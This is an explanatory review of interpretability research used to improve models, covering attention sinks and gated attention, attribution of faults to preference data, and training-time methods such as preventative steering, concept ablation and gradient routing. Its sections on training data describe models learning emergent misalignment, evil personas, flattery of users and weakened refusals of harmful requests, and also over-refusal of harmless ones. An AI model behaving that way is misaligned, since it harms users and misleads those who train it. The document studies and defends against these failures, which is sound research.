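Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour while trying to make chatbots run indefinitely by keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, and named it in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. With only those tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing the first four with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so their content hardly mattered. Their function was to absorb spare attention. The researchers then trained a small model with a dedicated sink token and found that it needed only that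 one token instead of four.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared over 30 variants, placing gates at five positions in the attention layer. In a model with 15 billion parameters, a gate on each head's output worked best, lowering perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. Adding about twice as many parameters elsewhere as the gate used lowered it only to 5.964. With the gate, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

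Qiu and colleagues proposed this explanation after making the comparison, then tested it with further variants. They restricted one gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so it could never close. The sink persisted, at 45.1%, but perplexity still fell to 5.900. About half of the benefit therefore did not depend on removing the sink. They attribute that part to the gate's non-linearity, which lets the layer compute functions that two successive matrix multiplications can't.

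Bondarenko and colleagues derived a gate from what they saw inside a model. The Qwen team later picked a very similar one by trial, so interpretability was not necessary for finding it. The Qwen paper names the earlier paper as the most closely related work.

### An explanation that came before the change

A follow-up from the Qwen team is closer to what Olah had in mind. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that certain fixed entries in the residual stream were very large for nearly every token, even in models whose gates had weakened the attention sinks. The models scale each entry by a learned weight just after normalisation. Most of those weights were near 1, but the weight for one of the large entries was as low as 0.004. This nearly erased the entry, so the model probably wasn't using it to carry information.

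They hypothesised that the large entry serves to shrink the others. Normalisation divides a list by its root mean square, so (1, 1, 1, 1) stays unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 9) becomes roughly (0.22, 0.22, 0.22, 1.96). A weight of 0.004 then reduces the last entry to nearly zero, and the other three stay small.

If that is right, removing the outliers should harm the model. Training did break down when the researchers capped activations at 100, so they added a small gate after each normalisation to control the scale of activations directly. In a model with about 24 billion parameters, this raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 52.71 to 54.79, although one mathematics test contributed almost two fifths of the gain. The hypothesis also explained why developers prefer an activation function called SwiGLU, which can produce huge values, to a bounded alternative. With the gates in place, the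 bounded version went from slightly worse than SwiGLU to very slightly better.

The explanation led the team to try gating, but they found out which kind of gate was useful by trial and error. A coarser gate, with one value for a token's whole list of activations, reduced the outliers about as much as the fine-grained one but left performance close to the baseline.

According to Qiu and colleagues, both remedies for attention sinks are now in released models. Qwen3-Next has gated attention, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS has learned sinks.

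### Rival explanations of the same fix

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, asked why the sink forms at the first token. A token in a language model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first one receives only its own value. Later tokens receive averages, which vary less. For example, the average of ten independent values has a tenth of the variance of a single value. In Llama-2-7B, the researchers stopped the token at position 10 from attending to anything before it, and it became a sink. Amplifying its output's variation around the mean had the same effect, but multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not.

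Li and colleagues concluded that each head's output should be rescaled to a standard size. In models with 152 million parameters, this change lowered the average validation loss over four training runs from 2.781 to 2.742. But the Qwen team had already tried nearly the same step in 2025 for a different reason, to supply a missing non-linearity, and it lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.847. Li and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. Both explanations are reasons to add the same component, so the better scores can't show which one is correct.

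Attention sinks may have no single explanation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes a pathway in which a few early blocks produce massive activations, which give rise to the sinks. But one of the 2025 Qwen gates cut the largest activations by almost 90% and still left 29.7% of attention on the first token. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found three components behind the sink in GPT-2 and noted that other models have sinks without one or another of them. It warns that many architectural fixes may not transfer between designs. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that a recent transformer variant that adds a second normalisation makes the problem worse.

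### Understanding against search

None of these papers tests Olah's condition that understanding must beat automated search. They compare a new design with an unmodified model or with alternatives that people chose, and never with a search program given the same computing budget.

The history of gated attention comes closest to a direct comparison between examining models and testing variants. Bondarenko and colleagues got the idea by examining existing models, which took little compute. The Qwen team used much more, training its 15-billion-parameter variants on 400 billion tokens each. But only the Qwen team's tests showed where a gate helps most and that it improves a large model, rather than just making a small one easier to compress. Prior knowledge guided those tests too, since people chose the positions and gates had been common in neural networks since the 1990s. Understanding models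 seems most useful for deciding what to try.

Published successes are also a selected sample. A researcher who visualises a network, changes the stride and gets a worse model has little to publish. Nobody knows how many failed attempts there are for each success, so the papers can't show how often looking inside a model leads to a better design. Controls like the random attention in *Zoology* support a particular diagnosis, but they don't measure that success rate. The sample is also small. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability, still calls the step from interpretation to model design an emerging direction. A fair test would give equal computing power to a team with interpretability tools and a team with a search program, and count every failure.

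### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" argues that computation eventually beats built-in human knowledge, which is a reason to expect the search program to win. On this view, someone who spends months diagnosing filters would do better to build a larger network.

Goodfire denies that it hand-codes networks. It replies that it wants to put more computation into backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients, and that it favours techniques that improve as computing power grows. This is a fair answer for methods that act during training, but it applies less well to architecture, because people set the architecture by hand before training starts.

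Registers and gates are more general changes than the attention rule in *Zoology*, because training determines how the network uses them. People wrote the *Zoology* rule, which allows attention only where a token has occurred before. The rule worked, but three layers of ordinary attention without it reached a lower perplexity (8.59 rather than 9.54) for about 1% more computation on the texts measured. This result fits Sutton's argument for general methods over hand-built ones. It was useful to discover that the model lacked attention, but restricting attention by hand made the model worse, at least on texts short enough for full attention to be practical.

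It is unclear whether the gains shrink as models and training runs grow. In the Qwen team's models with 1.7 billion parameters, the gate lowered perplexity by 0.095 after 400 billion training tokens and by 0.050 after 3.5 trillion, though other settings changed too. The gates after normalisation showed no such decline, adding 1.4 points to the benchmark average at 7 billion parameters and 2.1 at 24 billion.

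## Predicting what training data will teach, and repairing it

Developers can also change what a model learns by changing its data, if they know which examples to change. Anyone who read the pirate answers would notice the accent, but a preference dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, and a fault may come from a pattern that no reader would spot in a sample. Researchers call the search for the examples behind a behaviour training data attribution. The most direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but this requires a training run for each example. Researchers can use activations to estimate an example's effect with much less compute.

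### Tracing a fault to its examples

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri tried this on a fault that nobody had planted. They studied OLMo 2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter predecessor of Olmo 3. Before preference training with DPO, the model refused certain harmful requests. Afterward, it still refused them on their own but often complied if the user added a formatting instruction. On one request for misinformation, adding a 50-word limit raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to 95%.

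To describe the fault as a direction, the researchers took a prompt that the two versions of the model answered differently. They ran both answers through the earlier version and averaged the activations over each answer's tokens. The *behaviour difference vector* is the average for the later model's answer minus the average for the earlier model's answer. For each training pair, they computed a *datapoint difference vector* in the same way, subtracting the rejected response's average from the accepted one's. They then ranked the pairs by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

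cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The score ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. A pair with a high score rewards roughly the change the researchers want to explain.

A vector from a single prompt would be noisy, so they had another language model, Grok 4, write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept the 150 for which only the later model complied, and only when the request included the formatting instruction. They averaged the 150 vectors and called the result a probe, although they hadn't trained a classifier. To test whether this vector could cause the fault, they steered the earlier model with it. The model began to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, while its responses to those without one hardly changed.

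### A worked example of the ranking

Suppose activations have only two entries, one that rises with compliance and one that rises with the answer's length. The later model's answers comply and are longer, so the behaviour difference vector is (4, 3), which has magnitude 5.

| Training pair | Accepted minus rejected | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, accepted response complies, rejected one refuses | (4, 0) | 0.8 |
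| Harmless question, accepted response is longer | (0, 5) | 0.6 |
| Harmful request, accepted response refuses, rejected one complies | (−4, 0) | −0.8 |

The faulty pair correctly ranks first, but the harmless pair ranks close behind because the behaviour vector contains some length as well as compliance. Deleting enough pairs from the top of such a ranking will therefore remove harmless ones too.

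The example also shows why swapping the labels of a pair can do more than deleting it. Suppose that each pair pushes the model roughly by its difference vector. Two faulty pairs and one good pair then push compliance by 4 + 4 − 4 = 4, and the model learns to comply. Deleting one faulty pair leaves 4 − 4 = 0. Swapping its accepted and rejected responses instead turns (4, 0) into (−4, 0), which gives 4 − 4 − 4 = −4, so the model learns to refuse. In DPO the size of the push also depends on how the model currently orders the pair, so a swap won't have exactly twice the effect of a deletion.

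### Deleting, swapping and dropping sources

Xiao and Aranguri edited OLMo 2's preference dataset of 378,000 pairs, repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint, and tested the new models on 120 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Deleting the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful answers by 63%, while swapping the labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%.

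Most of the top-ranked pairs looked mislabelled, with an accepted response that complied with a harmful or explicit request and a rejected one that refused. Others are a matter of taste, such as a top-five pair whose prompt asked for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. A developer who doesn't mind satire would not want to swap those responses. Goodfire reports a small drop in mathematics performance after swapping. According to the appendix, swapping and deletion also made the models slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, although the main text says that deletion did no such harm.

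The largest reduction, 84%, came from removing every training pair that involved any of four language models. Twenty models had written the dataset's responses, and the accepted responses of these four appeared disproportionately often near the top of the ranking. The researchers tried four rankings, each of which picked out a different set of four models. The ranking that produced the 84% reduction compared each pair with all 150 behaviour vectors separately and kept the highest similarity, instead of using the average.

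They also compared the probe with two other methods. One, called LESS, finds pairs whose gradients resemble those of examples of the harmful behaviour. In the other, GPT-5-mini read each pair and rated how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. The probe did best when the researchers deleted 30,000 pairs, but both other methods beat it when they deleted the fewest pairs, which matters to developers who want to lose as little data as possible.

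Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge, not counting the cost of building the probe. The researchers found the 150 prompts by sampling 100 answers from each of two models to each of 8,000 requests, with and without the formatting instruction, and having GPT-5-mini score all 3.2 million answers. That is more than four times as many as the judge scored to rank the dataset. The gradient method shares this cost because it used the same 150 prompts, but the judge didn't need them. The probe therefore saves money only for someone who will use it repeatedly.

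### Attributing a concept instead of an answer

Gradient methods have a firmer theoretical basis, because they estimate what would happen if training gave an example more or less weight. The standard tool is the influence function:

influence = −(gradient of the behaviour) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on the training example)

The Hessian, H, is a table of how each entry of the loss gradient changes as each parameter changes. The "behaviour" is usually the loss on one test answer, which is a problem when people care about something broader than that answer's wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose violent advice happened to mention identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions traced the advice to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

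To fix this, they replace the test answer's loss with the strength of a concept in the activations, such as the output of a probe for malice. For the same answer, this method found data about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

Kowal and colleagues also show how this formula shrinks to something like Xiao and Aranguri's method. They drop the Hessian and ignore the way parameters link one input to another. What remains is approximately

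influence ≈ v · (activations for the training answer − activations for the model's own answer)

where v is the concept's direction. Earlier researchers had used this score with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. In preference data, the rejected response takes the place of the model's own answer. The cheapest version leaves out the second term and simply reads the concept from the training answer. Neither simplification holds in general, so the derivation shows how the methods are related without guaranteeing that they will agree.

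They tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four artificial datasets, each half harmless and half bad, then removed the top-ranked examples and retrained. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets but was no faster, taking about 1,170 seconds per thousand examples. The fastest scoring method took 57 seconds and did well where the bad examples resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed completely on a dataset of flawed maths solutions. This is presumably because the original model's activations don't represent a flawed solution as malicious, even though training on many of them can make the model malicious.

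The ranking of the methods changed on real data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on a public set of human-written conversations raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, and its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When the model was fine-tuned on only the safest 5% of the data, as chosen by the method that needs the least computation, it still reached 67 on the benchmark, with a malice score of 0.8. No other method did better. But this was an easy test, because malice was so rare to begin with.

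### Behaviours that filtering does not remove

All these results rest on the assumption that a limited number of examples teach the behaviour. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found that this assumption is often false. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on a 1% sample of its supervised data, about 25,000 examples, and chose seven behaviours that appeared after this training, such as heavy use of bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid. They then ranked the data using several methods, including probes, gradients, an LLM judge and an activation method modelled on Goodfire's.

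Removing the top 10% or 25% of examples rarely worked better than removing the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples paired "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet deleting the top 10% didn't reduce the model's use of such phrases. Removing every bold marker from the data didn't reduce its use of bold type either. Refusal was the exception, which fits Xiao and Aranguri's success with a fault in refusals.

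The methods themselves were not at fault, since all of them beat random removal in a test on a mixture of 6,000 risky financial tips and 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the whole mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 examples at random lowered this to 13.9%. Removing the same number chosen by a gradient method lowered it to 12.2%, by the activation method to 6.1%, by a trained probe to 2.7%, and by the LLM judge to zero. The judge did best, but the bad examples in this mixture were easy to recognise by reading them.

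Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already acquired an assistant's habits before supervised training began, and that almost any conversation data brings them out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the same behaviours. If they are right, no ranking of the fine-tuning data could have worked, because the model learned these habits at an earlier stage. Their run was small and covered only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't directly contradict the results for preference data.

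### Predicting the lesson before training

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what a preference dataset would teach a model before training on it, whereas attribution starts from a behaviour someone has already noticed. They studied Dolci, the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3's chat models, but made their predictions for a different model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been through supervised fine-tuning on Olmo 3's data.

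They trained an SAE on this model and ran it over every pair. A single SAE feature is often narrower than a behaviour, so they grouped features that tended to be active together into 814 clusters. To score a cluster on a pair, they counted its features active only in the accepted response, subtracted the number active only in the rejected one, and divided the result by the cluster's size. If a cluster has ten features, of which six are active only in the accepted response, one only in the rejected response and three in both, the score is (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5.

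They also sorted the pairs into 512 topics, using the features present in either response, regardless of whether that response was accepted or rejected. For each topic, they compared a cluster's average score inside the topic with its average outside it. If accepted responses are longer throughout the dataset, nearly every feature will appear in them more often, and the comparison cancels this out. An average of 0.5 inside a topic and 0.1 outside it leaves 0.4 that is specific to the topic. The output is a list of hypotheses, such as that training will strengthen compliance with a certain kind of request. A second version starts from the prompts and can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice.

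To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO. They gave Dolci prompts to the model before and after training, ran the SAE over the answers, and measured how much each cluster had changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9). The version that starts from prompts reached an R² of 0.58. Its clusters often covered only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

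An R² of 0.9 shows that a dataset's effect on these features is largely regular enough to calculate in advance, but it doesn't mean that the method predicts nine behaviours out of ten. The same SAE produced both the prediction and the measurement, so a change that the SAE can't represent wouldn't lower the score. The test prompts also came from the training data, and a model may behave differently on unfamiliar ones. Goodfire's companion post, *Predictive Data Debugging*, argues that the method works better than asking a language model to read the data, because the reader has to guess what the trained model will learn. The R² can't settle whether that is true, and Rosser and Lee's judge, which made that kind of guess, did better than their probe where the right answer was known.

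The method is more persuasive as a way to find things nobody would have tested for. It found preference pairs that rewarded the model for flattering users who wrote nonsensical physics, for linking to made-up web pages on sensitive subjects, and for identifying which benchmark a question came from. It also found a cluster of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and the model readily wrote such stories after DPO.

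### Did preference training make Olmo 3 less safe?

The most serious prediction was that training on Dolci would make models refuse fewer unsafe requests, because many of its accepted responses complied with such requests, often ones framed as fiction. Bhalla and colleagues report that this happened in Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama. A 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on a related dataset showed the same decline. DPO also made the models refuse fewer harmless requests, so some of the drop in refusals was a loss of excess caution.

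The developers' own results show the opposite. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B Instruct's refusal score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 87.7 before DPO to 94.3 after it. Bhalla and colleagues also used HarmBench, but they included other tests and used local reproductions of the official DPO models. Either difference might explain the conflict. When the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) later publicised the project, it described the decline in refusals as an established result. Until someone runs both sets of tests on the same checkpoints, it is safer to say that Dolci contains pairs that reward unsafe compliance than that it makes Olmo 3 less safe overall.

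### Repairing the lesson

Bhalla and colleagues tried several repairs during DPO: filtering the data, steering the activations, adding a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, and what they call reward shaping. Reward shaping gives a pair less weight when an unwanted concept already accounts for the preference. It adds a term inside the σ of the DPO formula for how much more the accepted response expresses the concept than the rejected one. If this term is 2, the pair's weight at the start of training is 0.12 instead of 0.5, so the pair has about a quarter of its usual effect.

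The researchers first tested the repairs on traits they had planted themselves. When they rewrote about 5% of the training data to mention goblins, the resulting model mentioned goblins in about half its answers to a set of benchmark questions. The repairs reduced this substantially. Deleting individual words worked less well on diffuse traits such as cheerfulness, which the model doesn't learn from any particular word.

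Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests across the two Olmo and two Llama models without also raising refusals of harmless ones. It kept much of the general improvement from DPO. It could also raise refusals beyond the level that training on the original data would have produced, whereas filtering can only remove effects of the data. The prompting method gave no consistent benefit, and the researchers left it out of these results.

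The repairs were much weaker when the activations didn't separate the target behaviour from similar ones. In one experiment on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the researchers tried to suppress one kind of formatting at a time, such as bold type or emoji. The other kinds usually declined too, because many of the probes were in effect detecting formatting in general. SAE features were more selective but removed less of the target. A developer who wants plain text might welcome this side effect, but a similar overlap would be dangerous if, for example, suppressing flattery also suppressed justified agreement.

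The pipeline is better at finding faults than at fixing them. Of four behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, only the made-up links fell by a statistically significant amount, and they were still more common than before DPO. Filtering out the strange fan fiction didn't stop DPO from strengthening it. The researchers then found a much larger cluster of it in the supervised data, so an earlier stage had already taught the behaviour. Rosser and Lee ran into the same problem.

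### Who has tested it, and on what

Goodfire is building these methods into Silico, a product for developers, and its post invites readers to sign up. The company therefore has a reason to lead with the 0.9 and the refusal results, although the post and the paper also report the failures. Kowal, who led the work on Concept Influence while at another organisation, also co-wrote the Goodfire paper. Rosser and Lee's study comes closest to an outside test, and its results were much less encouraging.

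Outsiders can repeat the Olmo experiments because Olmo's data, recipes and intermediate checkpoints are public, as Ai2 points out. Most companies publish none of these, so only their own staff could use the method on their models.

The evidence also comes mostly from small models. Xiao and Aranguri found that the fault in OLMo 2 was even stronger at 32 billion parameters, but they tested the fix only at seven billion. The Concept Influence experiments and the test that produced the R² of 0.9 went no higher than eight billion. Only the repairs to refusals were tested at 70 billion.

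In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so developers have no finished set of responses to inspect before training. They could sample answers from the starting model and analyse those, but the answers will change as the model improves, and the ones that exploit a flaw in the scoring may appear only late in the run. Goodfire plans to work on training with automatically checked answers and on live views of which concepts are growing stronger during a run.

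## Controlling what a model learns from each training step

Filtering and label swapping act on whole examples, so they can't separate two things a model could learn from the same example. If a developer deletes an arithmetic answer written in pirate speech, the arithmetic is lost along with the style. Other methods change the training step itself, or the conditions under which it happens, so that the model learns one without the other.

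### Reading the lessons in a gradient

The gradient that updates a model has one entry per parameter, and nobody can read it directly. While computing it, however, the training procedure also works out a gradient for the activations: for each token, how quickly the loss would rise if each entry in the residual stream went up. This list has the same length as an SAE's feature directions, so researchers can compare the two. Goodfire gives each feature a score:

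score = average over tokens of [ a × (d · g) ]

Here a is the feature's activation on a token, d is its direction, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream at that token. Training moves against the gradient, so a negative score means the step pushes the model towards more of the feature.

Suppose the arithmetic direction is (1, 0), the pirate direction is (0, 1), and the text has only two tokens.

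| Token | Gradient g | Arithmetic activation | Pirate activation | Arithmetic term | Pirate term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "56" | (−0.3, −0.1) | 2 | 1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| "matey" | (−0.1, −0.4) | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Average | | | | −0.3 | −0.65 |

By this measure, the step strengthens the accent about twice as much as the arithmetic. In Goodfire's real example, the strengthened features also included encouraging language and transitional phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with the accent or the arithmetic.

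Goodfire calls the method somewhat hacky. The gradient shows which change in the activations would lower the loss, but training changes the parameters, which affect the activations only indirectly. The formula also gives an inactive feature a score of zero, however strongly the gradient points along it. On "matey", the gradient has a small arithmetic component, but the arithmetic feature is inactive, so it scores zero. The list could therefore omit a lesson that the model barely represents yet.

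### Why deleting a lesson from the gradient can fail

The obvious next step is to delete the pirate part of the gradient and keep the rest. For a direction v of length 1, this means replacing g with

g′ = g − (g · v) v

On "matey", (−0.1, −0.4) becomes (−0.1, 0). According to Goodfire, this eventually fails because the model finds another way to express the concept.

A model with two parameters shows why. Its output is w₁ + w₂, both parameters start at 0, the target is 1, and the loss is the squared error. The gradient for each parameter is 2 × (output − 1), which is −2 at the start. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises both parameters to 0.2, and both eventually settle at 0.5.

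Suppose a developer decides that w₁ is the pirate parameter and freezes it at 0. The first step still raises w₂ to 0.2, the next raises it to 0.36, and after 20 steps the output is 0.99. Freezing w₁ slowed training, but the model still reached the target through w₂ alone. Freezing both parameters would prevent this, but in a real network, freezing every parameter that could produce the accent would probably also keep the model from learning much of the arithmetic.

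On The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath explained that components supporting pirate speech exist throughout a model. If developers delete the pirate-speech direction from the gradient halfway through the network, training uses later components instead.

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter version on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using training data that teaches an "evil" persona. A language model scored the trained model's answers for evil from 0 to 100. After one pass through the data, the score was 90.0 with ordinary training and 89.6 when the researchers deleted the gradient's component along the evil direction at every layer and every token. Later layers can't be the whole explanation here, because the deletion covered them too. Training presumably reached the same behaviour through other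 directions.

The evil direction does matter, though. When the researchers forced its component to push away from evil instead of deleting it, the score was only 0.5. Forcing it toward evil on harmless data raised the score from 0 to 97.7. But forcing the component in either direction for more than one pass made the model incoherent.

Training can also counteract a change that developers have already made to a model's weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined steering edits written into the weights of five models and found that ordinary fine-tuning could undo much of an edit's effect on behaviour while leaving the edit itself almost intact.

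### Removing the need to learn

Goodfire's response is that developers should change the conditions of training so that lowering the loss no longer requires learning the unwanted lesson, a principle it calls "not fighting backprop." In the two-parameter model, they could add a temporary number s, making the output w₁ + w₂ + s. If s is 1, the output already matches the target, so both gradients are zero and neither parameter changes. When the developers remove s after training, the output is 0, as it was before training.

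McGrath's example is inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for the unwanted behaviour in the prompt during training and leave the request out afterwards. With the pirate data, the prompt might include "Answer like a pirate." The model then gives "matey" a high probability, so the loss on that word is low and training changes the parameters less. Developers can do this without looking inside the model, but a related method supplies the accent through the model's activations.

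### Preventative steering

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering in their 2025 work on persona vectors. To get a persona vector for evil, researchers ask the model the same questions under an evil prompt and a helpful one. They keep the answers that fit their prompt, average the activations over each group of answers, and subtract the helpful average from the evil one. During fine-tuning, they steer the model with this vector at a chosen strength, then stop when training ends.

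Making the model more evil during training plays the same role as s in the two-parameter model, though it sounds backwards.

Grant and colleagues added the vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On moderately evil data, it cut the trained model's evil score from 34.3 to 1.3. On extreme data, the score fell from 91.7 to 33.3 at a strength of 2 and to 2.8 at a strength of 9. A random vector of the same size barely helped, so the effect depended on the vector's direction. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, steering cut the score for pirate speech from 95.2 to 2.5, but the same strength lowered the hallucination score only from 99.2 to 98.5.

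In the two-parameter model, the right strength seems to be the one that matches the data exactly, but strong steering overshoots. If s is 1.5, the output starts above the target, so training lowers the parameters until they sum to −0.5. Grant and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with the loss on evil text lowest at a strength of 0.75. At 2, the loss was higher than without steering, and training pushed the activations away from evil. This overshoot may explain why steering also reduced evil in models that already had the trait, in one case by 61 points compared with ordinary training. The usual account, in which the vector simply makes the evil text less surprising, is therefore incomplete.

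Preventative steering can also stop a model from learning things it is meant to learn. When Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil data in capital letters, ordinary training produced text that was 99.4% capitals. Steering at a strength of 2 reduced this to 50.8%, and with stronger steering the model didn't learn to write in capitals at all. Capitals are unrelated to evil, but the two always occurred together in the data, as the accent and the arithmetic do in the pirate answers.

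Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) report an independent test in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. In the smaller model, steering with an evil vector reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 96.6% on average, and results for the larger model were similar. With the medical data, for example, steering reduced the rate from 19.75% to 0.17%. Computing the vector took less than one GPU-hour.

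Steering did not stop the models from learning unfamiliar algebra or answering questions in Faroese, but it did stop a 3-billion-parameter model from improving at school mathematics through reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised the model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With weak steering, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with strong steering it fell to 38%. The model may have failed to improve because reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers, which it was writing while steered towards evil.

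Kaczér and colleagues got the best overall results from a method that doesn't read activations. They mixed 5% ordinary examples into the training data, chosen because misaligned models predicted them badly. This reduced misaligned answers by 94.3%, almost as much as steering, and interfered less with learning the task in the data. A simpler version with randomly chosen examples didn't harm reinforcement learning. Preventative steering works in some settings, but these results give developers little reason to prefer it when suitable data is available.

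To use this method, developers must know which trait to prevent, and the model must be able to express that trait so that they can extract a vector for it. Before training, they can check whether the vector reverses the gradient's push towards the trait, which gives some warning of failure. Grant and colleagues used this check to predict correctly that an evil vector would protect against flattery but a flattery vector wouldn't protect against evil. The check was wrong in other cases, including a hallucination vector that passed but gave little protection.

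### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes a concept from a model's activations during training. Developers identify a set of directions that represent the concept and delete the activations' components along those directions, in both the forward computation and the gradient. They stop deleting these components after training.

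CAFT resembles the gradient deletion that failed, but there are two differences. First, CAFT also removes the concept from the forward computation, so the rest of the network can't come to rely on it during training. Second, it is most useful when a model could fit the data by learning either something narrow or something broad. For example, a model might fit a set of insecure programs by learning to write insecure code or by becoming malicious in general. If w₁ stands for malice and w₂ for a habit of writing insecure code, blocking w₁ makes training use w₂, which is what the developers want. CAFT helps less with the pirate data because the accent is in the answers themselves, so any model that predicts them well must talk like a pirate.

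In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared CAFT with preventative steering and several other methods in nine experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each dataset taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one, such as answering in French and giving dangerous advice about extreme sports. They measured both traits on new prompts, so a method that stopped the model from learning either trait would score badly.

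On average, preventative steering offered one of the best trade-offs among the existing methods, while CAFT offered a worse one. The results varied widely between experiments, and the uncertainty was large. Because the wanted and unwanted traits both came from the same answers, the comparison may also have left out the cases that suit CAFT best, where a model could generalize either narrowly or broadly from its training data.

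CAFT requires developers to find the concept's directions before training. If they miss some, the model can still use the concept, and if they include too many, it loses information it needs for the intended task.

### Gradient routing

With gradient routing, developers let the model learn the unwanted lesson but control which parameters store it. In the two-parameter model, they could let pirate examples change only w₂ and then set w₂ to zero after training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) do this in *Gradient Routing* with masks, lists of numbers that let the gradient through some parts of the network and block it elsewhere. The masks depend on the training data and don't change the forward computation.

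In their smallest language-model experiment, the researchers trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of forests. They added neurons to the model, directed what it learned from selected words in forest stories into those neurons, and deleted them after training. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, this method removed more of the knowledge than filtering out the labelled stories did. However, the model also got worse at other stories, and the damage grew as they routed more data to the added neurons.

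Routing probably beat filtering because of an effect the researchers call absorption. Once the extra neurons had learned something about forests, they also helped to predict unlabelled forest stories, so the rest of the network had less to learn from those stories. The researchers found more evidence of absorption in a 303-million-parameter model. They routed only the word "California" to one entry in the residual stream, but that entry also became associated with words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

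Their largest language model had 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words related to virology to a small part of the network and then deleted that part. The deletion at first raised the loss more on general text (by 1.94) than on virology (by 1.69). They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text, then tried to restore its knowledge of virology by training on two examples. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology than before the deletion, but only 0.03 higher on general text.

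Developers must choose the data, the masks and the part of the network before training, and Cloud and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to these choices. Developers also need labels for some, but not necessarily all, of the unwanted data.

Riché and colleagues later trained a removable adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to produce only the unwanted trait. They froze it, attached it to the model, trained a second adapter on the mixed data, and discarded the first. Because the frozen adapter already supplied the unwanted trait, training put less pressure on the second to learn it. The basic version of this method suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than preventative steering did. The method requires examples of the unwanted trait, but it doesn't require finding a direction for it.

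### Patterning

Goodfire also cites patterning, which changes how much weight each piece of training data gets in order to produce a chosen internal structure. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start by measuring how parts of a model respond to small changes in the data. They collect these responses in a table, χ, so that

change in structure = χ × change in data weights

They then solve the equation in reverse to find the smallest change in the data weights that should give the structure they want. Suppose adding one unit of weight to repeated phrases strengthens circuit A by 2 and circuit B by 1, while adding one unit to word endings strengthens B by 1 and leaves A unchanged. To strengthen A by 1 without affecting B, developers would add 0.5 to repeated phrases and subtract 0.5 from word endings.

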